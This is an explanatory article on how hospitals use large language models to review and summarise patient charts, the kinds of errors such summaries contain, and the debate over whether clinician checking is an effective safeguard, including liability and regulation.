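# Generative AI for Reviewing Patient Charts: Clinician Checking and Safety Gates Before Deployment

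## How AI chart review works and where clinicians check it

Chart review means reading a patient's record to find or summarise what matters for a decision. Surgeons do it before an operation, and emergency physicians do it when nobody on the shift knows an arriving patient's history. Most hospitals keep these records in electronic health record (EHR) software, which holds notes, results, orders and medications. Many now give part of the reading to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate text in answer to a prompt. Hospitals generally require a clinician to check the output, but how much this protects patients is in dispute.

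Reading a chart takes a long time because the record is large and repetitive. Clinicians once wrote a diagnosis only in their notes. Now they also enter it in a coded field, and documents from other hospitals are added to the record. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel report in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that emergency physicians at their Brussels hospital spend an average of 20 minutes per patient reading this material before a consultation. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) gives a lower figure of about seven minutes for a clinician asked to summarise a chart. The Brussels figure is probably higher because a physician preparing for a real patient has to find the documents as well as condense them. Sneha Jain, a physician who tried Stanford's tool early, spoke in a Stanford announcement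 (2025) of "scouring every nook and cranny" of the record.

### One request through ChatEHR

Stanford's hospital built its own tool, ChatEHR, which lets staff ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in unusual detail. Its predecessor, a web page called SecureGPT, required staff to copy and paste chart text, which few people will do for a record covering several years. ChatEHR gives the model the record directly.

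A physician who wants to know whether a newly admitted patient has had chemotherapy recently can open a ChatEHR tab in the patient's chart. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* shows that this tab sits inside Epic, the commercial EHR that Stanford uses. From a menu, she chooses which kinds of data to load (such as notes, medication orders, laboratory results and records from other hospitals) and which dates to include. The model receives only the chart data she selects.

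The platform next gathers the patient's record. Most of it comes in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, but some content, such as referral records and transplant information, comes in its own formats. Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds. Answers for the largest records take up to 50 seconds, and gathering the record takes about two-thirds of that time.

The text then has to fit the model's context window, the limit on how much text an LLM can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Some Stanford records run to 20 million tokens, and only about 35% of queries in the first three months were under 120,000 tokens. The platform chooses a model based on the token count. If the record is still too long for that model's window, the platform splits it into chunks, processes them in parallel and combines the partial answers. Splitting may put a note from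 March and the June note that corrected it in different chunks, a risk that Shah and colleagues do not measure separately.

Along with the record and the question, the model receives standing instructions to use only the supplied record, leave gaps unfilled, and tell the user when information is missing or may fall outside the chosen dates. The answer appears in a chat window, where the physician can rate it or ask a follow-up question. About three-quarters of sessions end after a single exchange. At the time of the paper, ChatEHR did not link each statement to its place in the record, so physicians had to find the source themselves to check an answer. The team planned to add such links.

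Griot and colleagues' assistant at their hospital, the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, also sits inside Epic, but it runs on the hospital's own servers with Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Users can switch whole sources on or off, and the software picks the documents within them. It always includes the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, each with its date. It then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, stopping at 50,000 characters. It also takes the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports from the Brussels regional network, on the assumption, which will sometimes be wrong, that a discharge letter contains everything a clinician needs to know. Every answer lists the documents it is based on, and the user can open them from that list. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero*, which was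 still in testing in January 2026, also links to its sources.

### Four uses, and who looks at the output

Clinician review here means that a qualified clinician checks one AI output against the record or their own knowledge before it is used. A deployment gate is a decision point at which the whole tool may go further only if it meets criteria set in advance. Saint-Luc has something close to a deployment gate for new models. A group of volunteer physicians tries each model on real work for a fixed period, and their feedback determines whether everyone gets it. At Stanford, executives saw ChatEHR's pilot results before they allowed the wider release.

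How much falls to clinician review depends on what the hospital uses the tool for.

| Use | Who sees the output | Must anyone check it? | Does it enter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-visit or hospital-course summary | The clinician taking on the patient | Hospitals expect it, but the software rarely enforces it | Often not |
| Open question to the chart | The person who asked | Training tells users to verify; nothing stops them if they do not | Only if the user puts it in a note |
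| Draft document | The clinician who signs it, then every later reader | Yes, before signing | Yes, once signed |
| Automated screening of many charts | Staff who receive the flagged cases | Flagged charts only | Mainly through what staff do next |

A pre-visit summary gives a clinician the main points before seeing the patient, and a hospital-course summary does the same for a team taking over mid-stay. In a 2024 pilot at one Stanford ear, nose and throat clinic, the software condensed a year of notes into symptoms, medications, imaging results and the reason for referral. UCLA Health set tighter limits for a trial. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, the tool summarises at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters. Clinicians are not meant to place the summary in their notes, and the system does not store it in the chart. This keeps AI text out of the record, but someone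 later investigating a bad decision could not find the summary the clinician had read in the chart.

Open-ended questions leave more of the checking to the user. Stanford asked staff to watch a training video that stressed verifying answers before relying on them for decisions. At Saint-Luc, people ask for earlier test results, family history or a drug dose, which they can look up in the chart if they have doubts, but they also use the chat for other tasks. Griot and colleagues classed 36.8% of 14,910 conversations from 2025 as searches for specific information, 26.5% as summaries, 20.7% as note writing and 11.0% as clinical decision support. A hospital that approves a chat box is therefore approving several uses at once. The chat can also sit outside the EHR. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a link that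 lets clinicians reach patient records from within ChatGPT.

Drafts get the most formal check because a named person signs them. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, 2026) describes a pilot of drafted discharge summaries at a Dutch academic hospital, after which 91.3% of users intended to keep using the tool. At Memorial Hermann, a Houston health system, Epic's software drafts a plain-language note to the patient about a test result, and the clinician can edit it before it goes out (Memorial Hermann, 2026). If an error survives the signature (a residual error), it stays in the record, where the next physician and the next LLM will read it. A later summary can then repeat the error and still match its source.

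In automated screening, the model reads many charts and flags a few for review. *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) describes one such tool at Stanford, which flags patients with signs of infection after surgery for quality specialists to review. Because the specialists review flagged cases, their review gives them no reason to open a chart where the model missed an infection.

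### Three kinds of error

An invented case shows how a summary can go wrong. A 68-year-old woman comes to a clinic before a knee replacement. Her record lists apixaban, a blood thinner, at 5 mg twice a day for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It also includes a 2019 letter from another hospital describing a life-threatening reaction to cefazolin, an antibiotic commonly given before joint surgery. It contains no heart scans. An LLM writes this summary: "68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, on apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. Echocardiogram in March was normal. Awaiting knee replacement."

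The dose is an inaccuracy, a statement that contradicts the source record. The echocardiogram is a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the record supports. Researchers often count both as unsupported claims. The missing cefazolin reaction is an omission, clinically relevant information in the record that the summary leaves out.

An anaesthetist who doubts the dose can check the medication list in seconds. Checking the echocardiogram takes longer, because she has to search until she is satisfied that there isn't one. The summary omits the allergy, so she has no statement to check. Its three sentences would read the same if the patient had never reacted to anything, so she cannot learn anything about cefazolin by rereading them. She will catch the omission only if she reads the record itself or already knows the patient. Links to sources do not help, because each link starts from a statement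 in the summary.

Omissions are also hard to measure. Shah and colleagues estimated 2.33 unsupported claims per ChatEHR summary in late 2025, but their method only checks whether the record supports each passage of a summary, so it cannot count omissions. User reports do pick up some. In Saint-Luc's one-month pilot, physicians gave a reason for 16 negative ratings, of which six cited omissions and one cited a hallucination. These numbers are tiny (users rated 47 of 815 answers), and users can report only the omissions they notice. One of the reported omissions occurred because the hospital's software had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the model had none to summarise.

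In the one reported hallucination, the assistant wrote that the team was considering palliative care. The notes didn't mention this, but the physician confirmed that it was true and that nobody had written it down yet. It still counts as a hallucination under the definition above, which depends on whether the record supports a claim, not on whether the claim is true of the patient. By the same definition, a summary that copies a wrong diagnosis from an old note contains no unsupported claim.

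### How widely hospitals use it

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers on 9 September 2025. In about three months, 1,075 people completed the training and became routine users, and roughly 100 people used the tool on a given day. Shah and colleagues report 23,000 sessions for this period, but that is probably a count of answers, since their detailed count is 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers. Shah Lab, the Stanford group behind the paper, lists more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026.

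Saint-Luc expanded its assistant from a pilot with 28 physicians to the whole hospital, including nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, the assistant had 1,028 users, of whom 532 came back at least once a week. As the novelty wore off, the share of answers that users rated fell from 5.8% in the pilot to less than 1% in routine use.

Commercial tools are used on a much larger scale. Epic reported in February 2026 that clinicians were using its chart-summary feature more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 figure. By August, more than 300 health systems were using its summaries for physicians and nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic also told its customers that 68% of surveyed users had learned something new about a patient from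 summaries that included other hospitals' notes. These are Epic's own figures, and usage counts don't measure how often clinicians went back to the chart. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024.

### Three views of the check

People who agree on all of this still disagree about the clinician's check. Some hold that a clinician must check every summary before anyone acts on it, because the tool makes errors and the clinician is responsible for the decision. Others reply that busy people miss errors in fluent text, so a hospital that relies on them has a weak safeguard. Still others think some chart tasks can run without a clinician checking each case, as long as the hospital tests the tool beforehand and keeps measuring how often it fails.

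## The case for a clinician checking every summary

At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the US, adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions by itself. TechTarget quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that "there must always be transparency, accountability, and meaningful physician oversight."

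Oversight could mean reading each output or supervising the tool as a whole. OrthoSpineNews' *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* describes a stricter version of the AMA's position, with physicians "actively engaged in reviewing and validating AI outputs." Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) argue in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* that verification should be mandatory. Stanford also trains staff to verify ChatEHR's output.

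In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, Mohan Babu, Jeshurun Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 sources and concluded that LLM-based decision support is not ready for routine use without a clinician's supervision. They rated the need for oversight as very high for general LLMs but low to moderate for the older neural networks that read scans. Their case therefore depends on how reliable LLMs are now and could weaken as the models improve.

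Supporters give four main arguments, but only the one about fluent errors supports checking every summary. The others support narrower measures, such as checking text before it enters the record or naming a person who is responsible.

### Fluent text hides its errors

LLMs sometimes write false statements that read as smoothly as true ones, so a reader can't tell from the text which to doubt. A clinician who wants to act only on true statements therefore has to check every statement in the summary.

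The knee-replacement patient shows why this argument is persuasive. Her summary listed apixaban at 2.5 mg, but her record said 5 mg. The lower dose doesn't look odd because physicians do prescribe it to some patients. Moëll and Sand Aronsson add that no method can rid LLMs of hallucinations, so any plan for using them has to allow for some.

One objection is that the same reasoning applies to summaries written by people. A tired colleague's handover can also be fluent and wrong, yet hospitals don't ask the next physician to check every line. Supporters can answer that the colleague has usually met the patient, can answer questions by phone, and tends to write "dose unclear, ask daughter" when unsure. An LLM can flag gaps too, and ChatEHR's instructions tell it to, but it may not flag the sentences that are wrong.

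A harder objection is that some errors will remain whatever a hospital does, so the need for checking depends on how common and how serious they are. Suppose a clinician needs seven minutes to go through a chart, which is the National Academy of Medicine's figure for summarising a chart. If one summary in 20 contained a serious error, clinicians would find one for every 140 minutes of reading. If one in 100,000 did, finding it would take more than 11,000 hours, which clinicians could spend on patients. The case for checking every summary is therefore incomplete without an error rate, and measured rates vary widely by model and task.

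It also requires a more demanding check than hospitals usually describe. If errors look like the rest of the summary, rereading it won't reveal them, so the clinician has to compare it with the record. To catch omissions such as the cefazolin reaction, she has to read the chart itself.

Some supporters accept this. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe an intern who uses summaries of overnight events to prepare for morning rounds. They consider this useful if the intern also reads the nursing notes and alerts, and risky if the summary replaces them. Their position is consistent, but the extra reading takes up much of the time that hospitals bought the tool to save.

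### The clinician knows things the chart does not hold

A treatment decision should account for everything relevant about the patient. Some of that is not in the record, and the model's only input is the record. Someone who knows the rest therefore has to read the summary before anyone acts on it.

In *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025) write that generative AI lacks an understanding of context and cannot pick up sensory and nonverbal cues, and they want users to apply human judgement consistently to its outputs. Their literature search ended in August 2024, so their doubts about the models' reasoning are out of date. Their point about missing information holds up better, because even a more capable model cannot detect that a patient stopped taking her tablets last week if she has told only her daughter.

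This is a good reason for a clinician to make the decision, but a weaker reason to check the summary. The clinician would need to add what she knows even if the summary matched the record perfectly. The argument is also weakest when the clinician doesn't know the patient, which is when summaries are most useful. An emergency physician with an unconscious patient she has never met, or a doctor reading a summary before a first appointment, knows nothing about the patient that isn't in the chart.

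Talking to the patient can still catch an error that the record check would miss. An anaesthetist who asks about allergies before the knee replacement may hear about the cefazolin reaction without opening the 2019 letter. This works only if the patient is awake and remembers the drug's name. It is also not an option in retrospective work, such as searching last month's charts for surgical infections.

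Scott and colleagues divide uses of generative AI into five phases by risk and put record summaries in the first, alongside other documentation. They suggest that observational studies or checks after deployment could be enough to approve tools in that phase.

### Errors spread through the record

Once a clinician signs a note, later clinicians copy from it and later models summarise it. Checking those copies and summaries against the record will not expose an error in the note, because the note is now part of the record. The best time to catch the error is before the clinician signs.

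Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a hypothetical case in which an LLM drafting a discharge summary misreads a note about stopping a medicine and lists the medicine as continuing. A rushed resident skims the draft and signs it. The patient's primary care physician then keeps prescribing the medicine, and the patient is readmitted to hospital. The example shows how an error could spread, but not how often this happens.

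The same could happen to the knee-replacement patient if her surgeon pasted the AI summary into a signed clinic letter. The record would then contain two apixaban doses, and the next model might use either. It would also include a normal March echocardiogram, a scan the first summary hallucinated. A second summary that repeated this finding would link to the surgeon's signed letter as its source. Some systems would give such a letter extra weight, as Saint-Luc's does with recent discharge letters.

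This argument strongly supports checking drafts, referral letters and anything else that enters the record. It is weaker for a summary that one clinician reads and closes. Keeping summaries out of the chart, as UCLA Health's trial does, limits the spread of errors, although a physician who believes a wrong summary can still write the error into her own note. A careless signature can also do harm, because it gives the error a physician's authority.

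Errors can spread across patients as well as through one patient's record. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from NSO, a malpractice insurance provider for nurses, lists this as one reason to worry about AI. When Saint-Luc's software failed to index pathology results correctly, the fault could have affected any patient who had them. A clinician checking one summary sees only one missing result, so somebody has to collect reports from many clinicians to notice the pattern.

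### A licensed person has to answer for the decision

In *AI in clinical documentation*, Castro (2026) describes a physician reviewing a chart before morning rounds. An AI assistant has drafted the progress note, and an algorithm has predicted that the patient could deteriorate within 24 hours. The physician agrees with most of what he reads and clicks "sign." Castro asks who is responsible for the reasoning if the patient gets worse that night.

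According to the argument from accountability, a physician must check every summary. A patient who is harmed is owed an explanation from someone whom a court or licensing board can hold to account. Software cannot fill that role, and the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* covers a policy that AI cannot hold a medical licence. A physician can fill it, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a summary she never examined.

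The weak step in this argument is the one about fairness. The director of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of blood results that she never sees. She is responsible for how the laboratory runs, which means making sure that the machines are calibrated, the staff are trained, and control samples are used to detect when a machine has drifted. Few people think this unfair, because she has the authority and the information to do the job. A hospital could make a named physician responsible for a chart tool in the same way. The argument shows that someone must be responsible, but not that this person must read each output.

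The AMA accepts oversight of whole tools in a related field, insurance coverage review. It wants insurers' AI audited every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines. It also wants insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision, so it treats audits as an addition to individual review.

Patients might reject the laboratory comparison and expect a clinician to have read whatever AI wrote about them. Good survey evidence on this seems to be lacking. The closest figure comes from the patient advocate Grace Cordovano, who cited a recent survey, MedTech Dive reports, in saying that about 91% of patients want to know if AI is involved in decisions or communications about their care. This doesn't show that patients want a human check, since a hospital could tell every patient that AI summarised their record and still leave the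 summary unchecked.

### What happens in court

US malpractice law already makes clinicians answerable for decisions based on a wrong summary. According to NSO's slides, a patient has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, usually through negligence, and that the breach injured the patient.

Suppose the anaesthetist relies on the summary, gives cefazolin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The anaesthetist clearly owed the patient a duty of care, and the injury is plain, so the dispute would be about whether the anaesthetist breached that duty. That depends on what a reasonably careful anaesthetist would have done. If the anaesthetist neither looked at the allergy list nor asked the patient, the AI summary would be a poor defence, because those checks are routine. If the anaesthetist did both and found nothing, the patient's lawyers would have to argue that a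 careful anaesthetist would also have read a seven-year-old letter from another hospital, and expert witnesses could reasonably disagree about that.

A rule that clinicians must verify everything would help the patient's side in a lawsuit. Lawyers often use a hospital's own policies as evidence of what careful practice looks like, and they could use a training video like Stanford's the same way. A stricter rule makes it easier to show that a busy clinician broke it. Physicians who want universal review are therefore asking for a standard that could be used against them.

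Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. According to NSO's slides, few negligent injuries lead to claims, and there is little evidence of claims involving software. The standard of care may also change. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that it could come to include AI, and a physician might then be criticized for missing an old letter that a summary would have found. An earlier article, Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025), calls the physician's position "no-win" because physicians answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. Scott and colleagues think the law still has to define clinicians' liability when they justifiably accept or reject AI advice.

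The clinician may not be the only defendant. A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the clinicians it employs, and a patient can also sue it for choosing or maintaining a tool carelessly. Suing the developer is harder. NSO asks in its slides whether developers owe patients any duty when a human stands between the software and the patient. If courts decide that they don't, requiring a clinician's check will protect developers from lawsuits as well as patients from errors.

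Contracts can move the cost again. Software licences commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy, limit the damages a customer can recover, and make the customer responsible for how staff use the product. An indemnification clause goes further, because one party promises to cover the other's losses. If a patient won damages from a vendor, such a clause could let the vendor recover the money from the hospital. Hospitals and vendors rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to know how many chart tools come with these terms. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the liability framework the AMA released in October 2026 targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

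### Who should be responsible for the tool

Physicians' groups have objected for years to carrying this risk alone. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided." He also worried about a 2024 federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. Law360 quotes him telling a Stanford audience that under federal authority "you, solely the clinician, are liable now." That overstates the rule, which the AMA summarises as requiring physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such harm.

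In 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA (2026) set a deadline of 19 October and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argued that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. ATA Action, a telemedicine lobbying group, also asked for manufacturers to be held accountable, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier round of comments, hospitals and medical groups argued that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring AI devices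 after sale.

The providers are right about much of this. A developer knows when the model changes and can compare its errors across many hospitals, which a physician reading one chart cannot do. But a developer often can't see how a hospital has connected the tool to its records. Testing the model elsewhere would not have revealed Saint-Luc's indexing fault. Scott and colleagues want every tool validated on local data, even if a regulator has already approved it. The FDA's device rules also don't cover a chart summary tool that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

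Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that under the AMA's October framework, physicians, developers and healthcare organisations have distinct duties and each is expected to answer for its own part. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the AMA went further two weeks later, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients.

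This can be read as a professional group asking for control over AI without the legal risk or, more generously, as a proposal that physicians answer for careless checking while developers and hospitals answer for errors that a careful check would miss. Under the second reading, the developer or the hospital might be responsible for the omitted cefazolin letter. In practice, the two kinds of error would be hard to tell apart, because once a patient has been hurt, almost any error looks like one that a careful reader would have caught.

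The closest public version of developers' reply comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include health systems as well as device makers and AI model companies. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber wants the assessment of harm to consider how an output actually leads to treatment, including whether a human reviews it and how qualified that person is. It accepts that a line such as "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive. It also warns that poorly judged rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

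Developers can add that the clinician, not the developer, examines the patient, chooses which notes to load and decides on the treatment. The clinician is also often the last person able to stop a mistake. These are reasonable grounds for the FDA to count clinician review when it grades a tool's risk. But a developer could then face lighter requirements because a clinician checks the output, while the clinician takes the blame for whatever the check misses. The lighter requirements are justified only if clinicians catch most of the serious errors.

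## The case that clinician checking is a weak safeguard

Critics of clinician review argue that hospitals rarely know how many errors it stops. A clinician's signature shows that she accepted a summary, but not whether she compared every line with the chart or only glanced at the summary before clicking.

The missing number is the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 50 serious errors. If clinicians catch 80% of them, ten get through, and if they catch 20%, 40 get through. The hospital would have 1,000 signatures either way. Counting corrections doesn't reveal the catch rate either, because ten corrections could mean that clinicians caught all of ten errors or only ten of 50. On this view, clinician sign-off shouldn't count as a safety control until somebody has measured its catch rate.

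Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in a short JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying too heavily on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe and suggest ways to design for its limits. Later writers have been blunter. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, say current policy rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, accept that review often works but deny that this makes it dependable. They argue that being responsible for a note is different from being able to control its risks.

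Preston and colleagues, like many of the other critics, are writing about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. A physician checking a scribe's note can compare it with her memory of the consultation. She can't do that with a summary of a chart she has never opened, though she can go back to the record.

### Why attention slips

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Critics trace it to three conditions common on a ward: errors are rare, the draft looks finished, and the reader is busy.

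People watch a reliable machine less closely than an unreliable one. An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs, and miss the errors it does make. In Health Populi's *Dr Wachter bets on a giant leap for AI in health care* (2026), Robert Wachter, who co-wrote the JAMA commentary, recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to rely on a physician to catch the mistake of an AI that was right the last 20 times.

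*Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) reports that 94.7% of the notes in a 2024 scribe pilot at UC Davis Health had no serious error, so about one in 19 did. It also reports that physicians signed nearly 15% of notes without changing a word. Many of those unchanged notes may have needed no changes, so the 15% figure isn't a count of missed errors.

Errors in chart summaries may not be rare. ChatEHR's summaries averaged more than two unsupported claims each, which ought to keep readers alert. But a reader who doesn't notice the small errors will conclude that the tool is reliable and be no better prepared to catch a serious one.

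A better tool can be safer even if clinicians become less vigilant. In the earlier example, clinicians caught 40 of the 50 serious errors in 1,000 summaries. If a new model makes only five serious errors and its more relaxed readers catch two, three errors get through instead of ten. But each error caught then takes much more checking time. At three minutes a summary, checking all 1,000 takes 50 hours, which is 75 minutes per error caught with the old model and 25 hours with the new one.

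A finished draft also gives clinicians a starting point, and they may not move far from it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. AHRQ adds that people scrutinise an output less when it agrees with what they already suspect. An anaesthetist who expects a healthy heart has little reason to question a summary that reports a normal echocardiogram. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, worry that fluent drafts move clinicians from forming a view to approving one. Some physicians avoid this by writing the important parts themselves. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doesn't use her scribe's assessment and plan. In slides published with Lee's in *AI in Clinical Practice*, she explains that "writing IS part of my process for critical thinking."

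Workload also shortens the checks clinicians do. AHRQ says people rely too much on automation particularly when they are rushed or overloaded, which are the conditions that lead hospitals to buy these tools. Preston and colleagues add that a tool sold on saving time creates pressure to check its output quickly. The emergency physician John Lee, giving his impression rather than a measurement, describes human review in practice as a physician "reviewing in 5 seconds, managing 5 other things."

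Disagreeing with an AI tool can also take more work than agreeing. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who sees a benign thyroid cyst on ultrasound while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and she will be open to blame if the tool was right. Doubting a chart summary is less risky, but it still means searching the record, while accepting the summary takes almost no time.

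Hospitals usually respond by training staff to check the AI's output, as Stanford does with its video. Preston and colleagues cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor holding people accountable does much to reduce overreliance. If that holds for chart review, reminding clinicians to be careful will not help them catch many more errors.

### Why finding an omission means opening the chart

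However carefully the anaesthetist read the summary, she would not discover the cefazolin letter it left out, because nothing in the text points to it. Unless she already knows the patient or can ask her, she has to open the chart.

Hospitals can make some omissions easier to spot by requiring a line for drug reactions in every summary. A model that missed the letter would then have to write "none recorded," which the anaesthetist could check, but only by searching the record. The method also works only for items that someone thought to put on the form.

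Missing reasoning is harder to record on a form than a factual error. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64 Reddit threads, a few of which discussed AI-written documentation. Some contributors described going back to source records to reconstruct clinical reasoning that a draft had left out. Anonymous posts can't show how often this happens, but a count of factual errors would not include this work.

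### What a check costs in minutes

In an illustrative case, a chart takes 15 minutes to read and its summary takes two. Checking the facts the summary cites takes another three minutes if the tool links each one to its source.

| What the clinician reads | Total time | Time saved | Errors she could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart only | 15 minutes | None | Does not apply |
| The summary only | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | Those that clash with what she already knows |
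| The summary and its cited sources | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Inaccuracies and hallucinations among the facts she checks |
| The summary and the whole chart | 17 minutes | Minus 2 minutes | All kinds, including omissions |

Checking the cited facts would not turn up the cefazolin letter. To be sure of finding it, the anaesthetist must read the chart, and the tool then adds two minutes to her work. The summary may help her read faster, but she would save time only if she finished the chart in under 13 minutes.

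A hospital could compromise on a partial check. If she spent four more minutes on the allergy list and letters from other hospitals, she would still save six minutes and might well find the cefazolin letter, but she would not catch omissions from the rest of the chart.

Shah and colleagues estimate the value of ChatEHR's chat window without subtracting the time users spend checking its answers. They assume that each query saves ten minutes of searching. With about 100 daily users asking three questions each, this comes to 50 hours a day, or about $2.2 million a year at $120 an hour. Stanford expects its users to verify answers, and if each check took three minutes, the saving would fall to 35 hours a day, or about $1.5 million a year. The assumed ten minutes is also more than the seven minutes that the National Academy of Medicine gives for summarising a whole chart, although Stanford's records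 may be unusually long.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that saved time often comes in fragments too short to use. One of their automated screening tools spares staff about 120 chart reviews a day, or roughly four hours, but this does not translate directly into additional work. This helps the case for checking, because if a physician can't do much else with three spare minutes between patients, the hospital loses little by having them used for a check. The problem arises when managers fill the same minutes with more appointments, which Bala, an analyst who writes for a medical billing company, describes as booking them twice.

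### What critics want instead

Most of these critics would keep clinicians involved for now but stop treating their presence as proof of safety. They want hospitals to decide what clinician checking is for and then fund it.

Official guidance gives hospitals little help. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) examined 74 documents from regulators, governments and health services, 13 of which dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written notes. Those 13 treated the clinician's verification as the central safeguard, but few specified how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect the time. The legal scholar Nicholson Price told Michigan Law that hospitals must also specify what they expect the human to do, because explaining a result kindly is a different job from checking its accuracy. Similarly, a physician told to "review" a chart summary can't tell whether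 she should confirm three doses or read the chart.

Miura and colleagues call the work of checking AI text a "verification tax" and say physicians will do it by default unless someone else is given the job. They propose that in primary care, advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, should be the first to check drafts of visit notes and patient messages. The nurse would compare the draft with the chart, remove hallucinations, add context and refer anything worrying, such as conflicting histories or an implied new diagnosis, to a physician. Physicians would still sign off visit notes, and only an authorised prescriber could approve a change of medication. Clinics would protect the nurses' time, keep each draft alongside the edited version, and audit samples to detect changes in the model's behaviour.

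Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and Miura and colleagues recommend a pilot. It moves the 15 minutes of chart reading to a nurse without shortening it, though a nurse's time may cost less, and a nurse who coordinates the patient's care may know things that aren't in the chart. They admit that without extra staff the work could become invisible labour for nurses. Physicians may also skim whatever a nurse has approved, so that two signatures give little more protection than one. The plan has no category for summaries that a clinician reads before a visit and then closes. Sending those to a nurse first would add a delay that an emergency department could not accept.

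Time to check a summary is not enough if the reviewer can't act on what she finds. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by Davy van de Sande and colleagues that real oversight also requires knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A physician who notices that summaries keep leaving out pathology results can correct the one in front of her, but she can protect other patients only if the hospital gives her a way to get the tool fixed or switched off.

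Other proposals would change the tool so that it depends less on the clinician's sustained attention. In interviews reported in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, participants preferred having AI check a clinician's work to the reverse. In chart review, the physician would read the record first, and the model would then list what she might have missed. This should help with omissions, but it gives up most of the time the tool would save. Software can also do part of the checking.

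Finally, critics want hospitals to measure how well the clinician and the tool perform together. UCSF is building a platform that monitors automation bias as well as use of the tools, and Bala suggests tracking how many notes go out unedited. Editing rates are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a physician who changes nothing may have stopped reading or may have received good drafts. To measure the share of errors that clinicians catch, a hospital needs to know which errors were present. It could plant known errors in test summaries or have a second clinician reread a sample of charts in full. Both methods take more work, which may be why hospitals so often count signatures instead.

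### Why a weak check may still be worth keeping

Defenders of clinician review can accept most of this criticism and still argue for keeping the check. *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) describes a simulation in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient and the rest caught it. If clinicians also caught a quarter of serious errors in chart summaries, they would stop some that might otherwise reach patients. Critics reply that a weak check can do harm if a hospital relies on it and tests the tool less thoroughly. That risk justifies giving the check less credit in a safety assessment, but not abolishing it.

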